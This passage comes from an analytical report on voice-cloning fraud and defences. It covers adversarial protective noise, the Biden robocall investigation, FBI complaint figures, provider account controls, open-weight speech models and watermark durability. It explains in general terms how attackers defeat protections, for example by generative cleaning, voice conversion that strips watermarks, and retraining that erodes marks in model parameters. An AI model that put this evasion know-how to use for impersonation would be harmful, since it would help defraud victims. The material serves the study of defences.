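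Two other protections, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, failed on SeedVC even though Fan and colleagues designed the noise specifically to target it. SeedVC takes information about the speaker from the recording's spectrum as well as from its encoder, so misleading the encoder isn't enough. A developer can therefore weaken existing protections without meaning to, by changing how a model represents a voice.

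### What cleaning restores

Fan and colleagues mainly asked how much cleaning protected recordings helps an attacker. They tested AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard on six cloning systems, three text-to-speech and three voice conversion, using five sentences from each of 25 speakers. They kept the 739 of the 750 clones that had passed at least one of two speaker-verification systems when the recordings were unprotected.

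The table shows the share of clones that passed as the speaker. Ranges cover results from the two verification systems and, for simple processing, from two collections of methods.

| Protection | No cleaning | Simple processing | Best earlier generative cleaning | Fan and colleagues' cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC (2021) | 11% | 22–39% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| AntiFake (2023) | 15–16% | 11–19% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
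| VoiceGuard (2023) | 4% | 13–26% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

The figures for AttackVC and VoiceGuard leave out SeedVC, where they had failed anyway, so the table is kind to them.

Simple processing, such as filtering, compression and smoothing, recovered little and hardly helped at all against AntiFake. Generative cleaning rebuilds the recording using a model trained on clean speech. Earlier versions, which came from research on protecting speech and speaker recognition, removed much of the noise but also blurred the details that distinguish one voice from another. Fan and colleagues' method restores more of those details by using the words spoken, which protective noise usually leaves intact.

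In a listening test with 20 participants, clones made after this cleaning also sounded more like the real speaker than those made after earlier methods. This matters for fraud against relatives, who judge the voice by ear, without verification software.

Another group has since found a similar loss. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a speech model, reports that AntiFake's protection rate fell from 97% to 41% after cleaning with Fan and colleagues' method.

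#### Noise designed with cleaning in mind

A speaker who expects the recording to be cleaned can account for that when computing the noise. If p is the cleaning method, the software minimises cos(E(x), E(p(x + δ))), so that the noise still misleads the encoder after cleaning. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC and the voice-conversion system DiffVC. They assumed the speaker knew everything about both the cloning system and the cleaning method, which is far more than a real speaker would know.

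Redesigning the noise to account for cleaning helped a little, but not nearly enough. More than 80% of the clones still passed one of the verification systems, compared with about 94% in the main test, which used the original noise.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that no such noise exists. The cleaning method is random and has many steps, so the effect of each change to the noise is very hard to calculate, and Fan and colleagues had to approximate it. Tramèr and colleagues got past the thirteen defences they studied by adapting the attack to each one. Here the speaker is in the attacker's position, because the protective noise has to get past the cleaning method. Someone may yet find noise that survives this particular method, at least for one cloning system.

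### Protections published or tested in 2026

*Silence-the-Mimic*, from October 2026, tests protective noise against four kinds of simple processing. Without processing, a verification system rejected 98.8% of clones made with the voice-conversion model FreeVC. After processing, it rejected 91.2% to 99.6%, depending on the operation. The test covers only FreeVC. The noise was much less effective against another model, TriAAN-VC, with 43% to 68% of clones rejected even without processing.

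The same paper reports results on ElevenLabs, again without access to the company's model. Verification systems rejected 71.5% of clones made from recordings protected with the new method and 81.8% of those made from recordings protected with AntiFake. But the AntiFake recordings sounded much worse, with a very poor PESQ score of 1.22, compared with 2.47 for the new method. Louder noise protects better, but few people would publish a recording that sounds as bad as AntiFake's.

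*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested four protections on 18 recent open cloning models. The two strongest, SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC, made clones noticeably worse on most models. Jin and colleagues then ran SPEC-protected recordings through a widely used denoiser. The clones improved slightly on some models, but in most cases they were still less natural and less similar to the speaker than clones from clean recordings.

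Neither paper tested the generative cleaning that was effective in Fan and colleagues' study. Their results are consistent with the table above, where simple processing did little even against protections that generative cleaning largely defeated. Watermarks followed much the same pattern under speech enhancement. The 2026 protections may be stronger than AntiFake, but these tests can't establish that.

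*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) gives some reason not to dismiss protective noise, although it covers attackers who try to identify the speaker in a disguised recording, not attackers who clone voices. Most of the cleaning methods it tested weakened the noise, but they also distorted the speech and made the attack less effective. The protection therefore still made a successful attack harder. Protective noise also made cloning harder when attackers used the earlier cleaning methods, although Fan and colleagues' method removed much of that difficulty.

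### Why time favours the attacker

The speaker has to choose the noise before publishing a recording, while an attacker can choose the cleaning method and the cloning model at any time afterwards. In Fan and colleagues' tests, about 15% of clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings passed when the recordings weren't cleaned first. A new cleaning method in 2025 raised that share to between 66% and 76%. Someone who had posted a protected recording in 2023 could do nothing about the copies other people had already saved.

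Nobody can update the noise in a published file, so it has to withstand every method of defeating it that anyone invents while the recording is still useful for cloning. That may be a decade or longer, because an adult's voice may change little in that time. If there were a 30% chance each year that somebody published a method that defeats a given protection, the chance that the protection still worked after five years would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 30% is only an illustration, but the three protections in Fan and colleagues' study lasted between two and four years.

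An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also make many clones and compare them with the original recording, with no provider counting the attempts. One good clone is enough, so a speaker who publishes often gives the attacker more chances. In the worst result for *Silence-the-Mimic* after simple processing, 8.8% of clones passed. If outcomes were independent, the chance of getting at least one passable clone from ten protected recordings would be 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or about 60%. Outcomes for the same voice are probably related, so the true figure may be lower.

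All of this assumes that the attacker has only protected recordings. Most people who might start using protective noise already have unprotected speech online, and replacing a video with a protected version doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Friends, employers and event organisers also post recordings that the speaker had no chance to protect. Some models need only three seconds of speech, so an attacker may be able to clone a voice from a single old clip even if every later recording is protected.

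Fan and colleagues and *Silence-the-Mimic* both assume that the attacker can't record the victim directly. But an attacker who speaks to the victim in person or by phone can record them, and noise added to published files doesn't protect against that. Jin and colleagues describe Enkidu, a protection that can add noise to live speech and so could in principle cover calls. The speaker would have to run it on every call, and the noise would have to survive the phone network's compression without annoying the person at the other end.

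Protective noise is therefore most useful to someone with little speech online, against a user who simply uploads a clip to a cloning service and gives up if the result sounds wrong. Even then, more than a quarter of the ElevenLabs clones in the *Silence-the-Mimic* test passed. It offers almost no protection to a politician or podcaster with hours of old recordings in circulation.

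## Account controls, tracing and the record of known fraud

Account controls build on the provider's record of who requested a clip, when, and in whose voice. Voice conversion can erase the clip's watermark but not this record. The controls only affect attackers who use a provider, and they mostly help find the culprit afterwards. In the best-documented case, a 2024 robocall in President Biden's voice, investigators identified the man behind it within about two and a half weeks, but by December 2025 he had paid none of the penalties against him.

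### Identity, payment and bans

ElevenLabs says that it offers cloning only to customers who have verified their accounts with billing details, and that it permanently bans those who break its rules. Under its use policy, an attempt to break the rules counts as a violation even if it fails. The company put cloning behind a paywall in 2023, after people had used it to make celebrities say offensive things. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that ElevenLabs admitted the paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but argued that it makes users less anonymous.

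A valid payment card doesn't prove that the person using it is the cardholder. If an attacker uses a stolen card or someone else's account, tracing the payment or account leads to another victim. Attackers can also buy finished audio from a middleman, in which case the provider can at best trace the audio to the seller. Sharma and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Kaspersky that underground sellers charge $300 to $20,000 per minute for high-quality deepfakes.

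How much a ban hurts depends on how often the provider notices abuse. Suppose it notices each fraudulent clip with probability q, independently, and closes the account the first time. The account then yields on average

(1 − q)/q

clips before that happens. This is nine clips if q is 10% and one clip if q is 50%. At $5 for a new account, nine clips cost about 56 cents each, which is nothing to someone who steals thousands of dollars with a single call.

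A ban is more useful if the provider can recognise the same person behind a new account, for example from their device or payment card. The provider could also store the speaker embedding of the voice that led to the ban and refuse to clone that voice for anyone else without further evidence. The attacker can still move to another company. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many banned users return or how much fraud bans prevent.

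### Blocked voices

Some providers refuse to clone particular people. ElevenLabs states in its safety policy that it blocks "celebrity and other high risk voices", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. In a summary of the company's election safeguards, Plushcap calls the block on political figures "No-Go Voices".

The obvious way to build such a block is to store an embedding for each listed person and refuse any sample that comes too close to one of them. Long lists make this difficult. If an honest customer's voice falsely matches each listed voice with probability p, and the list has K voices, the chance of a wrongful refusal is

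1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

assuming independence. Alania-2's consent check wrongly matched different speakers 0.45% of the time. With that error rate and a list of 300 people, the block would refuse 74% of honest customers. Keeping wrongful refusals to 1% would require a p of about 0.003%, and so a much stricter definition of a match, which would let through more poor or altered recordings of the people on the list.

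An attacker could alter the reference recording until it no longer matches a voice on the provider's block list, much as a speaker adds noise to protect a recording from cloning. If the block and the cloning model use the same speaker encoder, the change would probably spoil the clone too. If they use different encoders, the clone might still work, so the provider would also have to compare the finished speech with the list. Neither check protects private individuals, whose relatives are the targets of family-emergency scams, because the list doesn't include them.

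### Screening the text

A text-to-speech provider receives the text before it generates the audio, so it can refuse a request before any harm is done. ElevenLabs combines automated moderation with human reviewers, according to Plushcap's summary. The Biden robocall urged people to save their vote for November, which a filter for election messages could plausibly catch.

Fraud against families is harder to recognise. In a case described below, the victim heard what sounded like her daughter saying that she loved her and was scared, which are lines a scriptwriter might also request. An accomplice made the demand for money and did not need a cloned voice to do so.

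An attacker can reword text that the provider refuses and try again. Voice conversion takes speech as input instead of text, so the provider has to transcribe the speech before judging it. The provider can do this for an uploaded recording but hardly for a live call, because the victim hears each phrase a fraction of a second after the fraudster says it, before the software can process the whole sentence.

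### Logs and fingerprints

An audio fingerprint is a compact description of a recording, such as the pattern of its strongest frequencies over time. The provider computes one for each clip it generates and stores it with the account's details. When a suspicious recording turns up, the provider computes its fingerprint and looks for the closest stored match. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint adds nothing to the audio. A provider that also keeps the audio can later apply a better kind of fingerprint to old clips.

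Attackers can't delete the stored fingerprint, but they can change the clip until it no longer matches. Voice conversion would probably be enough. Large archives also produce chance matches. If a provider compares a recording with 100 million stored clips, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the search will return about 100 wrong accounts along with the right one.

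The provider's log of requested texts may be more robust. A fraudster usually needs to keep the message unchanged, so investigators can transcribe the recording and search the log for its wording. A minute of speech takes up about a kilobyte as text, so storage costs little. A distinctive political message might lead to one account, while "Mom, please help me" would match many. The log would also reduce honest customers' privacy, because it would hold their unpublished books and private messages.

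ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio to the account that created it. Neither the company nor independent testers seem to have published a success rate, so the evidence that tracing works comes from individual cases.

### The robocall in President Biden's voice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, reconstructed the events from emails and subpoenas. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024. By 10:13 a.m. the magician had used ElevenLabs' website to make two versions in a voice like Biden's and sent them back. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

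On Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to potential voters in the state. The recording told them to save their vote for November. The calls displayed a phone number belonging to the household of a local organiser campaigning for Biden.

Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, reports that the magician needed less than 20 minutes and $1 to make the audio. ElevenLabs' paywall was therefore in place, but it cost him almost nothing. Any checks the company then had on voices and text evidently failed to stop him.

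#### Identifying the tool

The security company Pindrop published its analysis of the Biden robocall on 25 January. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes how the company's software removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip, reduced it to telephone quality and scored 155 quarter-second segments. The software also condensed the traces of synthesis into a list of numbers and compared them with those of 122 speech generators. Pindrop calculated a 99% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components.

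Comparing audio with known generators can't identify a generator that isn't in the collection, and a new system built from familiar parts might be mistaken for an old one. The analysis also identifies only the company, so only ElevenLabs could identify the customer. In this case, the magician later confirmed that Pindrop was right.

ElevenLabs' public classifier gave conflicting results. Pindrop got an 84% probability that the clip came from ElevenLabs. In March, Tuquero uploaded a copy from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and got 2%, or "very unlikely". The two files may have differed in compression or noise. Of the four free tools Tuquero tried, only one flagged the clip as probably synthetic. Detectors have improved since, but an investigator who relied on the public classifier at the time could have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs.

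#### Finding the people

By 26 January, five days after the calls and three days after the vote, ElevenLabs had traced the clip to an account and suspended its owner, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024). The company doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it found the account. In February it tightened its rules on impersonating public figures, GZERO Media reports.

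The suspension couldn't undo anything, because the audio had left ElevenLabs' servers on the Saturday morning. Even if a reviewer had noticed the clip and closed the account an hour later, Kramer would still have had the file and about 32 hours to use it.

ElevenLabs' records led only to the magician, but telephone records led to Kramer. An industry group traces illegal calls backwards by asking each phone company who handed it the call. The group identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corporation, whose equipment the calling company Voice Broadcasting had used. Life named Kramer as the client in its reply to the FCC's subpoena on 7 February. A fraudster who pays someone else to make the clone can stay out of the voice-cloning provider's records entirely, but will find it harder to stay out of the records of all the companies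 that place and carry the calls.

#### What happened to them

| Party | Role | Outcome by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Ordered the clone and the calls | $6 million fine, unpaid; acquitted of all criminal charges; owes three voters $22,500, unpaid |
| The magician | Made the clone | ElevenLabs suspended the account |
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls onto the phone network | Paid $1 million in a settlement with the FCC; settled with the voters |
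| Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | Placed the calls | Settled with the voters |

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false caller ID, so the fine didn't depend on the cloned voice. He never contested the fine. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he admitted arranging the calls. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not authorised it.

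Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) sets the damages at $2,500 per voter under federal and state law, tripled to $7,500 because he acted knowingly. Kramer ignored the lawsuit and lost by default in November 2025. The judge also barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. He told a reporter he would not pay, and has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

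Tracing went about as well as it could have, since the culprit lived in the United States, gave investigators an interview and had sent his instructions by email. But the main penalty known to have been paid came from a telephone company, which had money and a business to protect.

### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published on 6 April 2026, has the best recent figures on scale. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first edition to count those related to AI.

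| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Related to AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| – investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| – business email compromise | 135 | $30 million |
| – confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19 million |
| Confirmed voice clones | no figure | no figure |

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI and 4.3% of losses. Besides voice cloning, these figures include fake profiles, fake celebrity videos and chatbots that write romance messages. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. They may use a cloned voice to support the request, but the FBI doesn't state how often this happened.

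The report's closest figure to a measure of voice-cloning fraud is more than $5 million for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. That amount was reported by victims rather than confirmed by investigators.

The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, as PPC Land explains. The count therefore omits victims who never suspected a clone and includes those who mistook a human impersonator for AI. The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses are small compared with the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Another possible explanation is that many of these frauds used no AI.

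Surveys suggest a larger problem. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). Most victims evidently never complain to the FBI. But the survey, like the complaints, depends on people knowing whether the voice they heard was cloned.

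Victims of phone scams often can't know whether the voice they heard was cloned. A typical victim hears a few seconds of crying from someone the caller has already said is their child, and another person sobbing might be convincing in those conditions. People are poor at recognising clones even in listening tests, where they aren't afraid for a relative's life. Few victims record the call, so there is usually no audio to run through a detector, search for a watermark or compare with a provider's logs. Without audio, nobody can establish whether the caller used a cloning tool, or which one.

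### Known cases and the safeguards in their way

Sharma and colleagues searched four incident databases, including the FBI's, and kept 569 of 734 initial matches after reviewing them by hand. Members of the general public were the victims in 235 incidents, high-profile individuals in 150, celebrities in 112 and voice actors in 61. The collection shows what kinds of harm occur, from fraud and harassment to the unauthorised commercial use of actors' voices. It can't show how common each kind is, as the researchers state, and journalists are more likely to report the impersonation of a president than the theft of $5,000.

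In an unusually detailed family-emergency case from May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a few seconds of what sounded like the daughter in a panic, then kept Del Mastro on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She then called her daughter, who was at work. Arshad's account treats the voice as a clone, but it relies on Del Mastro's recognition of the voice and mentions no recording or forensic test.

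In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that a message was phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fake, and the worker paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

Another attack by live video call failed. The attackers posed as the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba and spoke to Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, who knew the real Kuleba. Sharma and colleagues report that the image and voice seemed authentic, and that suspicion arose only when the caller asked politically charged questions about American elections.

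| Case | Tool | Safeguard known to have been in the way | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | ElevenLabs | Paid account | Didn't prevent the clone; helped trace it |
| Del Mastro | Unknown, if any | None known | – |
| Arup | Unknown | Employee's suspicion of the first message | The video call overcame it |
| Cardin | Unknown | Target's judgement | Exposed the impostor |

The published accounts of three of the four cases don't name a generator, so these cases aren't evidence that a provider's safeguards, such as consent checks or watermarks, failed. The attackers may have avoided providers altogether. Successful safeguards are even harder to observe, because when a provider turns a fraudster away, there is no victim to file a complaint. Providers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many cloning requests they refuse, how many accounts they ban and how often police requests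 lead to an identified customer.

People who stopped a fraud did so without analysing the audio. Del Mastro's call to her daughter would have ended the deception at any point in those five hours. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies voices and persuasion, recommends in Arshad's article that families agree on a code word. A code word works equally well against any voice generator, if a frightened person remembers to ask for it.

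### When the money has gone

Freezing a payment helps a victim more than identifying the voice does, and it can be done without knowing whether the voice was real. In 2025 an FBI team that works with banks to stop fraudulent transfers handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and got $679 million (58%) frozen. These were cases the team heard about in time, and the frozen money equalled about 3% of all losses reported to the complaint centre that year.

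Speed matters more than the quality of the evidence. ElevenLabs took up to five days to suspend the robocall account, which is quick for an investigation. But a bank transfer may be unrecoverable within hours, and Del Mastro doesn't expect to get her money back.

Cryptocurrency makes recovery harder because usually no bank can reverse the payment. It was involved in 74% of AI-related losses according to one FBI table and 83% according to another.

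Tracing is also less useful when offenders are abroad. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to work for them. A provider that traces a clip to such a group may find only a stolen card and a foreign internet address, and the person who typed the text may be a trafficking victim. Police do sometimes make arrests across borders. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 the FBI and India's Central Bureau of Investigation broke up a network in Noida and arrested six people. But such operations take far longer than opening a new account.

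Tracing is a better deterrent against people with something to lose where they live. In another case collected by Sharma and colleagues, police in Maryland arrested a school athletic director on suspicion of cloning the principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks. A colleague with a grudge, a classmate or a political consultant may well hesitate if the provider has their real name and card details. To stop a criminal group that expects to lose every account it opens, the provider has to refuse the request before it delivers the audio.

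## Voice models that run outside a provider's control

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids consent checks, logs and bans, because no company receives the reference recording or the text. The remaining protections are those that other people apply. A bank can run a voice-clone detector on a call, speakers may have added noise meant to hinder cloning to their recordings, and a relative can ask for a code word.

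Ren and colleagues point out that users can also leave out a watermark if separate code adds it to the speech. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) try to avoid this in *NeuMark-Native* by writing the mark into the model's speech tokens before a decoder turns them into sound. But they add the mark with extra modules and leave the speech model and codec unchanged, so if a developer published the whole system, a user could presumably leave out those modules too.

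### VibeVoice and Chatterbox

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers, copying each voice from a sample. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reports that every file contained a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and a hidden watermark. Microsoft's terms limited the model to research and banned impersonation and live voice conversion in calls.

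Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft removed the speech-generation code because, according to the project's log, *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft gave no details there, so it isn't clear whether anyone had cloned a voice without permission, or whether the misused audio still had its disclaimer and watermark.

Microsoft couldn't take back the VibeVoice files people had already downloaded, and copies of the code survived elsewhere. About a year after the release, Microsoft still offered the smaller version's 1.5 billion parameters on its own model page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*. Its repository doesn't list the larger speech generator, which has 7 billion parameters, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using it.

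Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open-weight model, adds the company's Perth watermark by default. It does not add a spoken disclaimer, which would spoil the audio for honest users. However, users can switch the watermark off. Müller and Debus switched off the built-in watermarking when they built a research dataset with six open speech generators, including Chatterbox.

Many people leave a default alone, though. The detector vendor in Müller and Debus's study had trained its product on a lot of speech with Perth's mark, so whoever generated that speech had evidently kept the default. They had no reason to change it, and fraudsters have one only if they know that the mark exists and expect somebody to look for it. A spoken disclaimer would ruin a fraudulent call, so every fraudster has a reason to remove it. An inaudible mark may therefore stay in more fraudulent audio than an audible one, although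 nobody appears to have measured this.

### How close free models come to paid services

In *VibeVoice*, Microsoft researchers Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the model of that name with two hosted services and two other downloadable models. They had 24 people rate two-speaker podcasts for realism, expressiveness and personal preference on a five-point scale. Each person listened to the same eight scripts from every system, about six hours of audio in all. The researchers also used software to measure how closely the voices matched the reference recordings.

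| System | Access | Average rating | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-7B | Downloadable | 3.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | Hosted | 3.66 | – |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Downloadable | 3.54 | 0.55 |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | Hosted | 3.40 | 0.62 |
| Higgs Audio V2 | Downloadable | 2.99 | 0.54 |
| Sesame CSM | Downloadable | 2.89 | 0.69 |

The lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance. Ratings of each system had a standard deviation of about one point, and with 24 listeners and eight podcasts, a difference of 0.1 is about one standard error. The lead over ElevenLabs is probably real. But Microsoft tested its own model on long conversations, the task it designed the model for, and both hosted products were preview versions from 2025.

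A podcast is also a harder test than a fraudulent call, which may need only a few convincing sentences over a telephone line. In a call, sounding like a particular person matters more than staying expressive for seven minutes. The smaller VibeVoice did worse than ElevenLabs on likeness, while Sesame CSM did better despite having the lowest rating. Some free models were therefore already competitive in 2025. More free models have appeared since, including Drama 3 in October 2026.

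Many households could obtain the hardware needed to run a voice model. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*, Chatterbox runs almost in real time and needs 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer may have. Training such a model takes far more computing power. Peng and colleagues trained VibeVoice-1.5B for about 170 hours on 64 data-centre processors, or nearly 11,000 processor-hours, not counting the training of the language model they started from. Few fraudsters could do this, so most depend on someone else releasing a model.

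Using a downloaded model also takes some skill. Juvela describes open models as making voice cloning accessible to researchers and software engineers, a much smaller group than the people who can upload a clip to a website. However, one skilled person can package a model for many others. *TTS-Guard* describes an underground market in which sellers modify proprietary speech models and offer them through an API as new products. A buyer gets the convenience of a hosted service from a seller who has little reason to ask for consent.

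*TTS-Guard* proposes a way to identify the model behind such a service. The model's owner alters a clip of one speaker so that their model, or a modified copy, clones a different speaker of the owner's choice. Unrelated models should still clone the original speaker. A single query gave the expected result in 96.4% of attempts on protected models and a false match in 5.8% of attempts on unrelated ones. Combining 40 queries cut the false match rate to at most 0.5%. This method can expose a reseller, but it doesn't show who made a particular clip, and the owner can't query a model on a private computer.

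### Whether strict providers only move offenders elsewhere

If free models are nearly as good as paid ones, a fraudster whom a provider turns away can use a free one instead. Strict checks would then burden honest customers without reducing fraud. The strength of this displacement argument depends on how many fraudsters switch to free models.

Suppose a provider refuses a share b of fraudulent requests, and a share s of the people it refuses get an adequate clone elsewhere. Fraud that would have used this provider then falls by

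b(1 − s).

If a provider refuses 80% of fraudulent requests, fraud falls by only 4% if 95% of the refused users succeed elsewhere, and by 40% if half do. Nobody seems to have measured what share of refused users succeed elsewhere.

The results above suggest that s is high for organised groups. They can hire someone with the necessary skills, and a gaming computer costs little compared with what they take in. Displacement also makes these groups harder to catch, because running a model on a private computer requires no account that police could trace. People began misusing VibeVoice within eleven days of its release, so some misusers adopt downloadable models quickly, though it isn't clear from Microsoft's log whether anyone had turned them away before.

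Other offenders seem to prefer whatever is easiest. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice in 2024 paid ElevenLabs $1, although free cloning models such as YourTTS already existed. Underground sellers reportedly charge at least $300 a minute for high-quality deepfakes, which suggests that some customers can't make their own. An angry colleague or a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if a website requires a live recording of the victim. Strict checks therefore probably prevent more impulsive impersonation than organised fraud.

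Some people who give up on cloning will commit the same fraud without it, for instance by having an accomplice sob into the phone, so a drop in cloning would not reduce the number of victims by the same amount.

Speechify's stricter consent rules, in force since 23 September 2026, could help test the argument. If investigators regularly collected recordings from fraud cases and identified the generators, they could see whether Speechify's share fell and whether other generators took its place. However, few victims record their calls. A cheaper experiment would ask volunteers without programming experience to clone their own voices, half with a hosted service and half with a downloadable model, and count how many succeed within an hour. This would measure how difficult each method is for beginners, but not how determined real fraudsters are to overcome that difficulty.

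### What a developer can decide before release

A developer loses control of a voice model once people have copies of its parameters, so the useful decisions are those made before release. The safest choice is to keep cloning on the company's own servers, where consent checks and logs still work. However, detector developers use downloadable models to generate training examples, and people whose illness rules out a spoken consent check may depend on these models to restore their voices from old recordings. The developer could give detector companies generated samples instead, but patients would still need a human reviewer to approve their requests.

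A developer can also publish a model with only fixed voices. Microsoft did this in December 2025 with VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller text-to-speech model with a delay of about 300 milliseconds. Wiro, a company that hosts the model, offers 25 preset voices and no way to upload others. Wiro says Microsoft supplies the voices in an embedded format to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users apparently receive the encoded voices but not the tool for encoding new ones.

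A fraudster could still use separate voice-conversion software to change a preset voice into a victim's. But the same software can convert the fraudster's own speech, so a model limited to preset voices adds little to what the fraudster can already do. It helps criminals much less than a model that can clone anyone's voice from a sample.

Staged access is a compromise for developers who want to publish eventually. They can begin with a hosted trial, then give the parameters to approved researchers, and publish them only if neither stage reveals serious problems. Microsoft noticed misuse of VibeVoice in less than two weeks. If the same misuse had appeared in a hosted trial, the company could have stopped it before anyone had a copy. Approved researchers might leak the parameters, but the developer could put a different watermark in each researcher's copy to trace a leak.

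### How well marks in the parameters survive further training

Ren and colleagues' method makes such individual copies practical. It changes a layer of the decoder from its original parameters W₀ to

W′ = W₀ + BSA,

where A and B are small trained matrices, and S is a matrix calculated from the chosen message. Changing the message therefore requires recalculating only S. In clean speech, the reader recovered every bit of messages 16 and 32 bits long.

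Sound quality fell only slightly, with the PESQ score dropping from 3.25 to 3.21 for a 16-bit message. But Liu, Li and Yin (2026), in *VocBulwark*, found that an earlier way of marking the same type of vocoder lowered its score much more, from 3.66 to 2.59. They use an extra module for their own mark and assume that attackers have no access to the model, so it wasn't designed for open release.

Ren and colleagues didn't test whether their mark survives further training, and they left attacks that use access to the model's parameters to future work. The best evidence in audio comes from a music model. San Roman and colleagues marked 20,000 hours of music and trained MusicGen on it, so that the model learned to produce the mark. They then continued training it on a similar amount of unmarked music, at five strengths. The table shows how many clips a detector recognised when it wrongly flagged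 one unmarked clip in a thousand, and how far the output was from a reference collection (lower numbers are closer).

| Further training | Clips recognised | Distance from reference music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.07 |
| Gentlest | 76.5% | 2.91 |
| Second | 45.6% | 3.15 |
| Third | 7.9% | 3.34 |
| Fourth | 1.9% | 3.74 |
| Strongest | 1.8% | 3.64 |
| New model, unmarked music only | – | 3.84 |

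The mark survived well only under the gentlest retraining. San Roman argues that removing it isn't worthwhile, because the output ends up nearly as far from the reference music as that of a model trained from scratch. But the distance may grow because the model now imitates the new music, not because it sounds worse, and the researchers didn't ask listeners to judge the retrained models. The retraining also took only a tenth as many steps as the original training, though it used a huge collection of music, and an ordinary fraudster wouldn't have a comparable collection of speech.

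Less data may be enough to weaken a watermark. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, a 2026 study of image generators, researchers continued training two watermarked models on 50 unmarked images. Gentle training left 82% of the message bits correct in one model and 76% in the other, while stronger training left 70% and 65%. If the message had 16 bits and errors were independent, a detector that required at least 14 matching bits would recognise about 43% of the output at 82% accuracy and 5% at 65%.

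Text models have the same problem. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found that none of the existing watermarks they tested for open-weight language models survived common modifications, such as further training or merging two models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) introduces a more durable watermark, which a detector found in 70% of outputs after a little further training and 37% after more, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The best earlier methods had detection rates of 48% and 23%.

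A mark's location determines which changes it survives. A mark in the decoder survives retraining of the rest of the model but disappears if someone replaces the decoder. San Roman's mark largely survives a replacement decoder but is vulnerable to retraining. The detector still recognised 98% of clips with one replacement decoder and 95% with another, though at a false alarm rate of about 4%. If a developer used both kinds of mark, an attacker would have to replace the decoder and also retrain the model.

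New audio models might also pick up a mark from the recordings they are trained on. *LambdaMark* (2026) describes such a mark, which one model reproduced reliably even when only a small amount of its training data carried it. An earlier scheme, AudioMarkNet, worked with only one of the speech models tested. Marking public recordings could catch people who use them to adapt a model, but not someone who deliberately trains on unmarked speech.

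Most fraudsters won't retrain a model to remove its watermark, but one skilled person can do so and share the result. Everyone who downloads that version then gets speech without a watermark. Even if nobody shares such a model, a fraudster can still remove the watermark from the finished audio with voice conversion.

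## What the law requires of providers and how far their responsibility should go

Most law on cloned voices applies to the person who misuses a clone. Fewer rules apply to the company that supplied it, and the most specific of these require a mark in the audio.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Must a mark resist removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices (US, 2024) | Callers | Have the consent of the person called | No mark required |
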